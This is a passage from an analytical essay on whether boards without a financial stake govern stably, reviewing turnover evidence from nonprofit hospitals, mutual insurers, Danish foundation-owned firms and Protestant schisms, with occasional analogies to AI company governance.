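Hospitals allow a closer comparison of boards with and without financial incentives. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compared listed for-profit hospital systems with large nonprofit ones. The median outside director of a for-profit system earned about $270,000 a year and held about $594,000 of its shares, while outside directors of nonprofit systems typically earned nothing.

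Lewellen and colleagues measured turnover using the tax filings of about 2,000 nonprofit hospitals between 2000 and 2018. The chief executive changed in about 12 percent of hospital-years, close to the 11.16 percent for listed companies. The hospital figure includes deaths, acquisitions and moves to other employers, which Fee and colleagues excluded from the company figure, so a comparable hospital figure would be somewhat lower. These rates don't suggest that executive turnover is higher under unpaid directors than under directors who hold shares.

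Turnover rose as financial results worsened, from 10.8 percent a year in the fifth of hospitals with the best profit margins to 15.4 percent in the fifth with the worst. About 30 percent of the departures in the worst group would not have occurred at the best group's rate. Among the listed companies that Fee and colleagues studied, turnover almost doubles from the best fifth to the worst, so the equivalent share is nearly half.

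Part of this difference may come from how performance is measured. A share price reflects what investors expect in future years, so a board may learn more about its executive from a fall in the share price than from one year's profit margin. Lewellen and colleagues conclude that nonprofit executives' jobs depend less on performance than those of for-profit executives. However, they estimate turnover only for nonprofits, so their conclusion relies on comparison with other research.

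Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, found the opposite using data from the early 1990s. The link between turnover and return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the hospital owns) appeared stronger in nonprofit hospitals than in for-profit hospitals or other companies. But only about 6 percent of the hospitals they studied were for-profit, so the direct comparison between the two kinds of hospital depends on a small group. Neither study settles which kind of board is more demanding, but both contradict the idea that nonprofit boards ignore financial results.

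It is less clear that nonprofit boards enforce the mission. Lewellen and colleagues found that executives were not reliably more likely to leave when a hospital gave less charity care, admitted fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), or had more deaths or readmissions. Turnover was related to patient satisfaction. It was about two percentage points higher when the share of patients who would not recommend the hospital was one standard deviation higher. Brickley and Van Horn likewise found no sign that nonprofit hospitals gave their executives explicit incentives to concentrate on altruistic work.

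The directors of these hospitals had no financial stake, yet they reacted to losses much more consistently than to failures of care. This counts against the expectation that such directors will concentrate on the mission. One reason may be that losses are easy to see and threaten the hospital's survival, while a board can argue for years about whether the hospital gives enough free care.

Eldenburg, Hermalin and colleagues (2001), in *Hospital Governance, Performance Objectives, and Organizational Form*, studied for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals in California. Chief executives were more likely to leave after poor performance, high administrative costs, or large amounts of uncompensated care (treatment nobody pays for), whereas directors were more likely to leave when the hospital provided little uncompensated care. The strength of these effects varied with ownership, and Eldenburg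 and colleagues infer that the boards were pursuing different goals. If so, where executive turnover depends little on profit, directors may be judging the executive by something else rather than neglecting oversight.

Outside pressure also affects how often nonprofit boards change executives. *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?* (Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould, 2005) covers about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996, when health maintenance organizations were spreading through the United States. These insurers limit patients' choice of hospital and bargain hard over prices. Bertrand and colleagues found that executive turnover rose where the insurers gained ground, and that the increase was concentrated in the less profitable hospitals. These boards became quicker to change executives when money was tight, although their directors' own finances were not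 at risk.

Changing legal form seems to be disruptive in itself. *Executive Turnover and the Legal Environment*, a study of a random sample of California hospitals from 1960 to 1995, reports that turnover rose when hospitals converted from for-profit to nonprofit and when they converted the other way. If the absence of owners caused instability, turnover should rise after a conversion to nonprofit and fall after a conversion to for-profit, at least once the hospital had settled down. The rise in both directions fits Besley and Ghatak's prediction that a change of mission unsettles an organization, but it would also occur if new controllers prefer to appoint their own people.

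The clearest difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals is how often outsiders take them over. In the sample that Lewellen and colleagues studied, hospital systems acquired 4.8 percent of for-profit hospitals a year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. Nonprofits with poor finances were half as likely as for-profits to be targets. When a nonprofit was taken over, its chief executive turnover was almost ten percentage points above normal in that year and the two years after.

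More than half of the gap in takeover rates between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals came from state rules that require an attorney general, a court or another agency to approve the sale of a nonprofit. Lewellen and colleagues checked this by comparing hospitals in the same local market but in different states, and by examining what happened when a state's attorney general changed party. So the law protects nonprofit executives from removal, whatever their directors' motives. Paying those directors in shares would not change the approval rules.

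### Mutual insurers and university presidents

Policyholders own a mutual insurance company and elect its directors, but they have no shares to sell. Mutuals are another useful test because they compete directly with shareholder-owned insurers. He and Sommer (2011) studied American property and liability insurers and found that chief executives of shareholder-owned companies were more likely to leave after poor underwriting results, which measure how premiums compare with claims and costs. They found no such relationship in mutuals, even after accounting for differences in board structure.

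*Organizational Form, Ownership Structure, and CEO Turnover* (Cheng, Cummins and Lin, 2017) examined 976 insurers from 1993 to 2006 and found that non-routine CEO departures, which exclude ordinary successions, were less common in mutuals than in listed insurers without a controlling family. Together, the two studies are the best evidence for the entrenchment theory, and they count against the view that boards without shareholders dismiss executives too readily.

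These findings are not good evidence that directors need a financial stake, however. Cheng and colleagues found the lowest turnover in family-controlled insurers whose chief executive belonged to the family. Lin's earlier study, *Organizational Form, Ownership Structure and Top Executive Turnover* (2011), found the lowest turnover, and the weakest link between non-routine turnover and performance, in insurers owned by their own managers. These executives had a great deal of money at stake and were the hardest to remove. But outsiders employed as chief executives of listed, family-controlled insurers were among the most likely to lose their jobs. The cases differ in whether somebody other than the executive has both the power and a reason to dismiss the executive.

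Mutual insurers also differ from organizations with mission-only incentives because their policyholders have money at stake, but those policyholders seldom vote. NAMIC's *What It Means*, an explainer from a trade association for mutual insurers, cites a 1998 report on eight life insurance companies in which 48,702 of about 19 million eligible policyholders voted, fewer than three in a thousand. NAMIC adds that policyholders may not mind results that would anger shareholders, because weak underwriting profits can mean cheap insurance. A board that keeps an executive after such results may therefore be serving its members well.

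In *Are all mutuals the same?* (2021), Cheng, Cummins and Lin report that non-routine executive turnover was lowest in mutuals controlled by a family and highest in those controlled by an association. Associations may be able to monitor executives more closely than scattered policyholders can, though the difference in turnover does not prove this.

Presidents of private nonprofit universities in the United States are also more likely to leave when the university performs badly, and smaller boards are more likely to replace the president of a struggling university. These comparisons are among nonprofits, so they don't show how a university with owners would behave.

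### What new executives say about their boards

Turnover figures show that an executive left, but not how well the board and the executive got on beforehand. In *Exploring Nonprofit Executive Turnover*, Stewart (2016) compared the executives' names on successive tax filings for a random sample of 2,000 nonprofits and found that 441 had changed executive at least once. Stewart then contacted 100 of those with recent changes and interviewed 40 of the new executives. The table shows why their predecessors left in the 38 cases for which Stewart recorded a reason.

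| Reason the previous executive left | Cases |
|---|---|
| Voluntary retirement | 9 |
| Dismissal for wrongdoing | 8 |
| Mutual agreement with the board | 6 |
| Personal reasons | 5 |
| New job elsewhere | 5 |
| Involuntary retirement | 2 |
| Dismissal without cause | 2 |
| No reason given | 1 |

Twelve of the 38 departures, or 32 percent, were clearly against the executive's wishes. Counting the six mutual agreements as forced brings the total to 18, or 47 percent, so Stewart's description of the departures as predominantly forced is right only if some of those attributed to "personal reasons" were forced too. With so few cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 32 percent figure runs from about 19 to 47 percent.

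Stewart's forced share looks higher than the 26 percent Jenter and Kanaan found in companies, and far higher than the 9 percent from press reports, but Stewart heard from people inside the organization, while the company figures depend on public information. Jenter and Lewellen mention research on confidential board minutes that found forced departures outsiders could not see. Interviews with new company executives would probably also reveal more.

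The company estimate of 38 to 55 percent for performance-induced departures can't substitute for a rate of forced departures, because it excludes successful executives fired for misconduct and includes struggling ones who retire early without being pushed. Eight of the 38 nonprofit executives lost their jobs over wrongdoing, and their organizations may have been doing well at the time.

Several interviewees blamed the board for the trouble they had inherited. One, who had followed a series of short-lived executives, said the board "can't assume that every one of my predecessors was an idiot". Another called the previous executive for help and learned that the retirement had not been voluntary. A third found out early on that the nonprofit owed $4 million in government overpayments from the previous executive's time, and suspected that boards hide such problems from recruits for fear that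 nobody would take the job.

Some conflicts continued after the executive left. Nine of the former executives stayed involved in the organization. Five interviewees described predecessors who had arranged, with or without the board's support, to keep some control over the position. Others had predecessors who sat on the board or criticized the new executive to staff. Executives whose predecessors had been dismissed for impropriety found that the board was nervous and came close to micromanaging them.

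Staff also left in 24 of the 40 cases, though the new executive dismissed some of them. Staff turnover was less common when the old executive had left on good terms. One interviewee said more than half of the staff left. Executive changes and staff departures often happen together, even in small charities where no rival company is trying to hire the staff.

The interviews describe boards that did too little as well as boards that interfered. Just over half of the executives who answered had received a performance evaluation in the previous year, and many had asked for it. Stewart also cites a 2011 survey of nonprofit executives by Cornelius, Moyers and Bell, in which nearly half had not been evaluated by their board in the past year. Fewer than half of those evaluated found the evaluation useful.

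That survey is the best evidence here on relations between boards and executives, and it fits entrenchment theory, in which directors avoid awkward conversations. Its findings could also explain why dismissal for wrongdoing was so common among Stewart's cases, since a board that rarely reviews its executive may not discover a problem until it is serious enough for dismissal. This is only a possible explanation, because Stewart did not compare boards that evaluated their executives with boards that did not.

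Boards also seem more willing to dismiss a chief executive when someone else can run the organization. Nonprofits with more than one senior paid executive were more likely to have lost their chief executive through dismissal than those with only one. In a small charity, the directors may have to do the job themselves until they find a successor. Only 17 of the 40 organizations appointed an interim executive, and only five had a succession plan. In *Nonprofit exec turnover more turbulent than previously thought* (Shipman, 2016), Stewart says that nonprofit boards do not become more functional in times of turmoil, and that a new executive will not solve a problem with the board.

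These interviews cannot show how common conflict is. Stewart spoke only to organizations that had changed executives, so boards that put up with a bad executive for years do not appear. The new executives had usually not seen the quarrels themselves, and some had reason to blame their predecessors. The study also had no comparison group of companies, so directors who own shares may hide problems from recruits and neglect evaluations just as often.

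### Plans to leave and raw counts

In the same 2011 survey, 67 percent of nonprofit executives planned to leave within five years. That figure does not reliably predict instability, because people often stay longer than they intend to and those who are fired by the board rarely plan for it. At the 12 percent annual turnover rate that Lewellen and colleagues found in nonprofit hospitals, about 47 percent of organizations would change executives at least once in five years. Some of the 67 percent were also approaching retirement, which is unrelated to the board's behavior.

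Actual departures are also hard to count. Stewart found 441 executive changes among 2,000 nonprofits in filings from 2005 to 2012, or about 3 percent a year. But the executives whose successors Stewart interviewed had stayed 10.6 years on average, which implies a rate of about 9 percent. Stewart's count probably missed many changes, because nonprofits' filings are often incomplete and an organization that changed executives twice counts only once. Comparing the 3 percent with the 11 percent for listed companies would wrongly suggest that nonprofit executives are almost four times as secure.

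Raw totals are more misleading because they leave out the number of organizations. Suppose 120 executives left 1,000 nonprofits last year and 80 left 500 companies. The companies had the higher turnover rate, 16 percent compared with 12 percent, even though more nonprofit executives left. A sector's total can also rise from one year to the next because more organizations have opened, or because the list has been expanded to include smaller ones.

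Turnover figures also depend on how long each company is observed. Jenter and Kanaan's 3,365 departures came from 3,042 companies over 17 years. The yearly rate would be 6.5 percent if every company was in the data throughout, or 11 percent if the average company was there for ten years. Yearly rates avoid this problem, and the American College of Healthcare Executives (ACHE) publishes them for American hospitals back to 1981 in *CEO Turnover in Hospitals*.

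## Companies controlled by foundations

Enterprise foundations, which control companies, allow a narrower comparison than nonprofit hospitals do. A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders, so it differs from a for-profit one in several ways at once. A company controlled by a foundation is an ordinary business with shares, salaries and often some outside shareholders, but the foundation's directors have no financial stake in it.

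### How an enterprise foundation works

Most enterprise foundations begin when a company's founder gives the company away. In Denmark, according to Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), the founder irrevocably transfers a controlling block of shares, often all of them, to a nonprofit with its own charter and board. The founder usually wants the company to survive, sometimes under the family name, and fears that later owners would sell it or strip its assets. Under the non-distribution constraint, the people who inherit control cannot profit from doing either.

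A foundation's board normally chooses its own new members. Some charters reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder or let an outside body appoint directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the directors of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. Directors' flat fees average a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what listed Danish companies pay, and a tenth of directors receive nothing. Government offices check that foundations follow the law and their charters. They can replace a board only for gross violations, which do not include bad management, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case in which they had done so. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement.

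These foundations' mission is often to serve the company they control. In the working draft *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) found that 68 percent of 119 Danish charters made serving the company's interests a goal. Most foundations also donate to research or other good causes, but Danish law sets no minimum for these donations.

The best evidence comes from Denmark because foundation control is common there and the government keeps a register. Hansmann and Thomsen reported that foundations controlled about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. *Europe's quiet champions of responsible ownership deserve better law*, from ECGI, a European network of governance scholars, gives Bosch, Inter IKEA, Rolex and La Caixa as other examples. The United States has few such companies because a 1969 tax law effectively stopped private foundations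 from owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares.

### Executives and directors in Denmark

*The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) compares companies wholly or partly owned by foundations with other Danish joint-stock companies from 2003 to 2011. It excludes companies with fewer than 20 employees, foreign-owned companies, and financial and real estate firms. The remaining sample covers about 50,000 company-years, with 230 to 319 foundation-owned companies each year.

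The directors in this study sit on the company's own board, which supervises the executives. The foundation's directors, who have the mission-only incentives, sit above that board, and Børsting and colleagues did not measure their turnover.

Foundation-owned companies lost at least one executive in 15 percent of company-years, compared with 11 percent for other companies, and at least one director in 36 percent, compared with 27 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less stable, because they are larger and have more executives and directors who could leave. To account for this, the table shows the average number of departures divided by the average number of people in post, for companies with at least 100 employees.

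| | Executives, foundation-owned | Executives, other companies | Directors, foundation-owned | Directors, other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years with at least one departure | 17% | 17% | 41% | 39% |
| Departures a year per 100 people in post | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Rise in the odds of a departure in a loss-making year | 195% | 160% | 19% | 55% |

Børsting and colleagues also adjusted for company size, industry, year and reliance on debt. After these adjustments, the odds of a departure (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were about 22 percent lower under foundation ownership in the larger companies, for both executives and directors. Among all companies with at least 20 employees, the odds were about 15 percent lower for directors, and the difference for executives was too small to distinguish from zero.

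The last row of the table shows how turnover responds to poor results. The two figures for executives are statistically indistinguishable, so foundation-owned companies were no slower than others to lose executives when they made a loss. Directors of foundation-owned companies seem to have been more likely than other directors to keep their seats after a loss, but this result is weak because it meets only a lenient statistical test and disappears when the previous year's loss replaces the current year's. The paper's abstract describes foundation-owned companies as more likely to replace directors after a loss, but the estimates and the conclusion both contradict this.

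Under the entrenchment theory, turnover should be lower and less closely tied to performance. In Denmark, turnover was lower at larger foundation-owned companies, but the link between executive turnover and performance was not weaker. Børsting and colleagues suggest that foundations take losses seriously because they avoid borrowing and don't like selling shares to outsiders, so the company must fund itself. The data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, and they count a company as foundation-owned however small the foundation's holding. Still, nothing here suggests that boards dismiss executives more readily when the ultimate owners have no financial stake.

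The same four researchers refined this work in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which covers 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012. The two papers use much the same records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Foundation-owned companies again lost more managers than other companies before adjustment (0.13 a year, compared with 0.07) and fewer after it. The adjusted gap was 0.07 managers a year, as large as the whole average for other companies, so it depends heavily on how the researchers allowed for the number of managers.

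The effect of losses is clearer in this paper. In the year after a loss, the foundation-owned companies' advantage disappeared, and they lost slightly more managers than other companies (a gap of −0.07 plus an extra 0.09). Compared with family-owned companies, they lost 0.07 more. Thomsen and colleagues think owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. This explanation would also fit the results for insurers. However, among companies with at least 100 employees, the extra response to losses was not statistically clear.

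### Why boards of listed companies look different

Kaya and Thomsen's draft *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, which shares its title with a paper by Hansmann and Thomsen, seems to contradict these findings. They examined 137 listed foundation-owned companies around the world from 2003 to 2020 and matched each by industry and size to one family-controlled and one investor-controlled company. Directors served an average of 6.2 years in foundation-owned companies and 7.4 years in the others, although Kaya and Thomsen had expected longer tenure under a permanent owner.

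Most of that gap comes from the family-controlled companies, whose directors served about three years longer than those of foundation-owned companies. The gap with investor-controlled companies must therefore be less than 1.2 years. Also, 87 of the 137 foundation-owned companies are Nordic or Germanic, compared with only 52 of the 274 companies in the comparison group, and national rules influence how long directors stay. Denmark's governance code for listed companies, for example, stops treating directors as independent after 12 years.

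The Danish studies compare mostly unlisted companies, to which that code does not apply, with other Danish companies. In 2011, half the directors of foundation-owned companies in Denmark had served for at least 12 years, compared with 41 percent at other Danish companies. Both results can be right, since a long-serving director is unremarkable in an unlisted company but awkward in a listed one.

Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation directors serve longer than directors of listed Danish companies, so a listed company controlled by a foundation can have a very stable owner and still change its own directors fairly often. Kaya and Thomsen also found that the chief executive chaired the board in only 5 percent of foundation-owned companies, compared with 35 percent of the others. Some of that gap also reflects nationality, but the boards of foundation-owned companies do not appear to be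 captured by executives.

### Long lives and careful founders

Thomsen and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of foundation-owned companies lasted more than 40 years, compared with 10 percent of others, after allowing for companies still operating when the data ended. The earlier draft had put the share for foundation-owned companies at 60 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to the choice of data.

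Founders typically transfer a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so the foundation-owned group leaves out businesses that failed young. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only companies that had survived to age 30. By age 60, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies no longer existed, compared with 80 percent of the others. This comparison is fairer, but founders may still choose foundation ownership for businesses they expect to last.

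The researchers also count a takeover as the end of a company. Many founders set up foundations to prevent a sale, and some charters forbid it. Part of the difference in survival therefore reflects founders' wishes rather than the companies' health. The yearly rate at which foundation-controlled companies closed or were absorbed was not significantly lower than that of family-owned companies.

Lower debt may also help explain why foundation-owned companies have few crises. Owners' money, including retained profits, financed 52 percent of their assets on average, compared with 42 percent at other companies. The gap remained after adjustment, even compared with family firms. A company with little debt has fewer lenders who can force it to change course when results are bad. Relying on its own profits for funding could also slow a company's growth, but Hansmann and Thomsen report that sales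 grew by an average of 6 percent a year at both foundation-owned and listed companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2008.

### Keeping the foundation at a distance

Some foundations supervise their companies better than others. Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes. Some foundations had their own board, staff and offices, while others were barely separate from the company. In 39 percent of cases the two boards overlapped completely, so the directors were supervising themselves.

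They called this separation "managerial distance" and scored it from 0 to 6, with one point for each of the following:

- no more than two people sit on both boards;
- outsiders own some of the company's shares;
- the shares trade on a stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
- the foundation has a separate address;
- its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, compared with an average of about 5 percent. Companies with separate boards earned 6.6 percent, while those with more overlap earned 3.8 percent. Companies with a little overlap did better than those with none, probably because the foundation needs someone who knows the company.

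About 6.5 percent of chief executives left each year, a low rate by international standards. Each extra point of distance also nearly doubled the odds of a change. Poor profits had more effect on turnover where distance was high, and no significant effect at zero distance. The entrenchment theory is therefore most accurate at zero distance, which includes only foundations that are barely separate from their companies.

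The foundation directors received fixed fees regardless of the score, so pay cannot explain the difference. Hansmann and Thomsen offer three other explanations. Directors outside the company are harder for its executives to lobby. They are less prone to groupthink and to overconfidence about plans they helped make. They may also come to identify with the foundation and judge the company much as an outside owner would. Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners".

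Profitable companies might find it easier to attract outside shareholders, which would raise their distance score. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this using 1998 data on the 84 companies with enough information. Distance in 1998 predicted profits years later, but profits in 1998 did not predict distance. That makes reverse causation less likely, though one year's profits are a poor measure of a company's quality. A more serious limitation is that the effect was small and statistically insignificant among companies wholly owned by foundations, which made up more than half the sample. So some of the benefit may come from outside shareholders who complain, even though they cannot outvote the foundation.

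Danish banking foundations had the opposite arrangement until 2011, because the law required more than half of their directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Several of these banks took excessive risks and failed in the financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the lack of an active owner. The legislature then dropped the requirement. The banks fit the pattern of quiet years followed by a crisis, and the remedy was to separate the boards rather than give the directors shares.

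### Hershey, 2002

Statistics from companies whose foundations haven't tried to use their power are of little help in understanding what happens when one does. Hershey, the chocolate maker, is one of the few large companies in the United States controlled this way. A trust for the Milton Hershey School, which the company's founder set up for poor children, has held most of the voting shares for about a century.

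In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the company so that the school's wealth would no longer depend on one business. The share price jumped. Employees, local residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale because they feared for jobs in the town of Hershey. In September the attorney general, who was running for governor, won a temporary court order against the sale. The trustees then gave up, and the share price fell back.

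The trustees had the votes and a plausible reason to sell, but a public official with legal authority over charities stopped them. They lost control to that official rather than to executives or to investors, who stood to gain from a sale. State attorneys general seldom have the money to oversee charities closely, but one will find it for a case that voters care about.

Legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later studied how the share price moved and concluded that the trust's control was costing shareholders and the school a great deal. Hansmann and Thomsen are unconvinced, noting that the study covers a single decision at a single company and that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around that decision. A jump in the share price on news of a sale shows what a buyer might pay for control, but not that the company was badly run.

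### Novo Nordisk, 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had no such trouble in 2025. It controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk by holding a majority of the votes through an investment company, Novo Holdings. After disappointing sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, Novo Nordisk named Mike Doustdar as its new chief executive in August, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*.

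The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how much to change the board. In a statement reprinted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the company said its board wanted to add a few new skills while keeping some continuity, whereas the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation had enough votes to decide the matter, the board called a special shareholders' meeting. On the same day, October 21, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own candidates.

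Seven of Novo Nordisk's twelve directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at the November 14 meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The four employee-elected directors and the head of Novo Holdings stayed. Shareholders elected four new directors, with Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

The conflict was open, and more than half of Novo Nordisk's board left. The episode would look like a severe breakdown if judged only by departures and headlines. But the foundation got what it wanted 24 days after announcing its candidates, and no outsider reversed the decision, so the foundation stayed in control of the company throughout.

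The foundation's directors could not gain personally from a higher share price, yet they pushed for change over commercial problems. This contradicts the idea that directors without a stake don't care about results. It also shows the limits of separating foundation and company, since the foundation gave up some of its distance in a crisis to get closer control. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* quoted Sørensen telling investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want". He planned to stay for two or three years, and Novo Holdings named a new chair of its own to take over from him.

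### Holding a company for income or for a purpose

Hershey's trustees wanted to make a school's wealth safer, and Novo Nordisk's foundation wanted its drug company to recover. Neither was trying to make its company earn less, which seriously limits what an AI company can learn from these cases. The same limit applies to most of the Danish data.

Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, divide nonprofit-controlled companies into two types. Income-generating companies, such as Novo Nordisk, Rolex and IKEA, earn money that the nonprofit spends on its mission elsewhere. Eldar and Ørberg argue that these companies seek profit much as their competitors do. Socially oriented companies pursue the mission through the business itself, for example by employing people who struggle to find work, buying from poor farmers, or developing a technology responsibly. Their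 leading example of this type was OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring, which they think moved it toward the income-generating type.

The types can overlap. At the clothing company Patagonia, one nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a separate trust holds the votes and makes sure that production follows environmental standards. The split was for tax reasons, but it also means that the trust does not depend on the dividends.

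An income-generating company's profits may never reach the charity's beneficiaries, while outside investors may push a socially oriented company away from its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg therefore want the law to protect the nonprofit's independence from the company's investors, and are less concerned about its ties to founders and donors.

A foundation that holds a company for income has the common measure of success that Hansmann thought owners needed, although its directors hold no shares. The stability that the turnover studies found in Denmark may therefore come from this shared goal, with personal stakes adding little. If so, directors can agree without a financial stake, but a mission with no clear measure of success could still divide a board.

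Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) gives some support to the idea that charity and profit can coexist. In a sample covering more than 40 countries, listed foundation-owned companies did at least as well as similar family-owned and investor-owned ones. Companies under charitable foundations also did at least as well as those under foundations that pay a founder's family. Hansmann and Thomsen had expected a general charitable purpose to sharpen directors' interest in profit, but it explained the least of their six measures of distance. So directors don't seem to need a cause to fund in order to look after the business.

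Foundations appear to accept some costs to benefit others. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies protected employment better during a crisis, and Kaya and Thomsen found that they had lower carbon emissions relative to assets. But keeping staff through a recession can be profitable later, and the difference in emissions may partly reflect the countries where these companies operate. Any sacrifice in these cases is also far smaller than the one a foundation would make by ordering its company to withhold its most profitable product.

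A foundation that did so would face pressures that are rare in the Danish samples. Suppose a foundation with 60 percent of the votes and a right to 30 percent of the profits cancels a product worth $1 billion. The foundation loses $300 million that it could have spent on its causes, and the other shareholders lose $700 million. The foundation's directors lose nothing themselves, and they can still use its votes to replace the company's board if it refuses, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did. They have this legal power even when the mission conflicts with profit.

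A foundation's votes don't make staff stay or investors provide more money. A brewery that pays for its own growth can survive an unpopular decision by its owner more easily than a company that must raise billions from outsiders every year, and most of the Danish companies paid for their own growth. The two breakdowns Fried and Reiter studied, at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, both involved a purpose that could cost investors money. No study here compares turnover or conflict in Eldar and Ørberg's two types, so the Danish evidence gives only weak grounds for confidence in a board whose mission requires it to turn down profit. It is still good grounds for rejecting the claim that governance by directors without a financial stake is generally unstable.

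## Factional disputes and splits

A foundation can use its votes to replace a company's directors, but not to make anyone stay. Turnover figures for chief executives and directors also don't capture the failure people most often expect of mission-driven organizations, in which believers quarrel over what the mission requires and some of them leave together. They expect this because people who joined for the money will tolerate a decision they dislike while the money lasts, whereas people who joined for a cause have little reason to stay once they think the organization has betrayed it.

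### Factions, splits and resignations

A faction is a group within an organization whose members act together against its leaders or a rival group. If they leave to form their own organization, the result is a split, or in churches a schism. One person's resignation in protest is not a split, even if it is widely publicized, but a series of such resignations may be a sign that a faction exists.

Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, call infighting "remarkably pronounced" in political organizing, but they also object that scholars often confuse different kinds of conflict and their consequences. They cite the dispute between Booker T. Washington, who advised Black Americans to proceed gradually and accommodate white oppression, and W.E.B. Du Bois, who wanted constant agitation and direct action. The dispute made the choice between the two strategies clearer. Gerlach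 (2001) writes in *Structure of Social Movements* that groups divide over ideology and tactics, but that some also spin off new cells on purpose. A count of splits will therefore include some that the groups intended.

### What leaving costs

People will leave when the benefits of going elsewhere, including relief at no longer serving a policy they think is wrong, outweigh what they would lose. They may lose salary, colleagues, reputation and any financial stake they would have to forfeit. Employees and members of a charity have no shares to forfeit, so, all else equal, charities would lose dissenters more easily than companies do.

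Shares give people only a limited reason to stay, because companies usually grant them in stages, a process known as vesting, and someone who leaves forfeits only the unvested part. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of vested shares and has another $1 million vesting next year. Leaving would cost the engineer $1 million, so if a rival offered $2 million in shares, the engineer would gain by accepting. Someone who can sell $4 million of shares can also afford to live without a salary. A faction that leaves to found another company can expect to own much of it, whereas the founders of a new charity will own none of it.

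Members of a nonprofit can also lose something by leaving. Nobody can take a share of its assets, so a departing group may have to give up the name, the buildings and the savings. Sociologists John Sutton and Mark Chaves describe two deterrents to leaving in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990* (2004). Some denominations own their congregations' property, which makes it very hard for a congregation to break away. Some also influence which ministers get jobs, and because ministers seldom move between denominations, ambitious ministers will avoid disloyal congregations.

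### A century of Protestant schisms

Churches are a good test of whether shared belief makes organizations fall apart, since members have no financial stake and many consider the disputed points sacred. Sutton and Chaves followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations in the United States. They counted a schism when some of a denomination's congregations gave their loyalty and resources to a new national organization.

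They found 68 schisms in 9,358 denomination-years (one denomination in one year), or about 0.7 percent a year. At a constant rate, a denomination would average almost 140 years between schisms. With 68 events, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.6 to 0.9 percent, so the estimate is far more precise than any based on the two breakdowns Fried and Reiter studied.

That is a low rate for organizations with a reputation for quarreling, but it omits many departures, such as families that move to another church and congregations that leave on their own. Sutton and Chaves also excluded Catholics, Episcopalians, Pentecostals and Mormons, as well as denominations that never reached 1,000 members, for which the records are poor.

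One argument is that every denomination has disagreements, and that schism usually begins when national leaders try to tighten or extend their control. Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784, but they split only about sixty years later, when one side used its authority to settle the question. A compromise from 1816 barred slaveholders from church office only where state law allowed them to free their slaves. In 1844 a southern bishop acquired slaves by inheritance and marriage in Georgia, where the law forbade freeing them. He had not broken the rule, but the church's national conference tried to remove him anyway, and in 1846 the southern delegates formed their own church.

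Staff at an AI company may likewise disagree for years about how dangerous its models are and split only when the board halts one. If so, a lack of open conflict before the halt would not help much in predicting how staff would react to it.

#### What made a schism more likely

Sutton and Chaves tested their idea by estimating how the risk changes with time. For a denomination outside the main liberal federation of churches, their final model gives a yearly rate of

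exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln *t* + 0.435 ln *m*),

where *t* is the number of years since the denomination's founding or latest merger and *m* is its membership in thousands. If the most recent event was a schism, −6.180 becomes −7.833 and −0.451 becomes +0.105. The table applies the formula to a denomination with 100,000 members.

| Years since the event | Yearly risk after a founding or merger | Yearly risk after a schism |
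|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.74% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.54% | 0.37% |
| 20 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Over the twenty years, these rates add up to about a 12 percent chance of schism after a founding or merger and 7 percent after a schism. Sutton and Chaves think a schism lowers the risk of another for a time because it separates the people who were fighting and leaves the members of each side more alike. This supports the possibility that both organizations work better after a split, as Besley and Ghatak's model of schools and teachers also implied.

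The evidence is weaker for mergers than for foundings. When Sutton and Chaves estimated their effects separately, the risk of schism seemed to fall just after a merger and rise later, the opposite of what they expected. The estimates were too imprecise to distinguish mergers from foundings, so Sutton and Chaves combined the two. The safest reading is that new denominations are fragile and that several famous schisms followed mergers.

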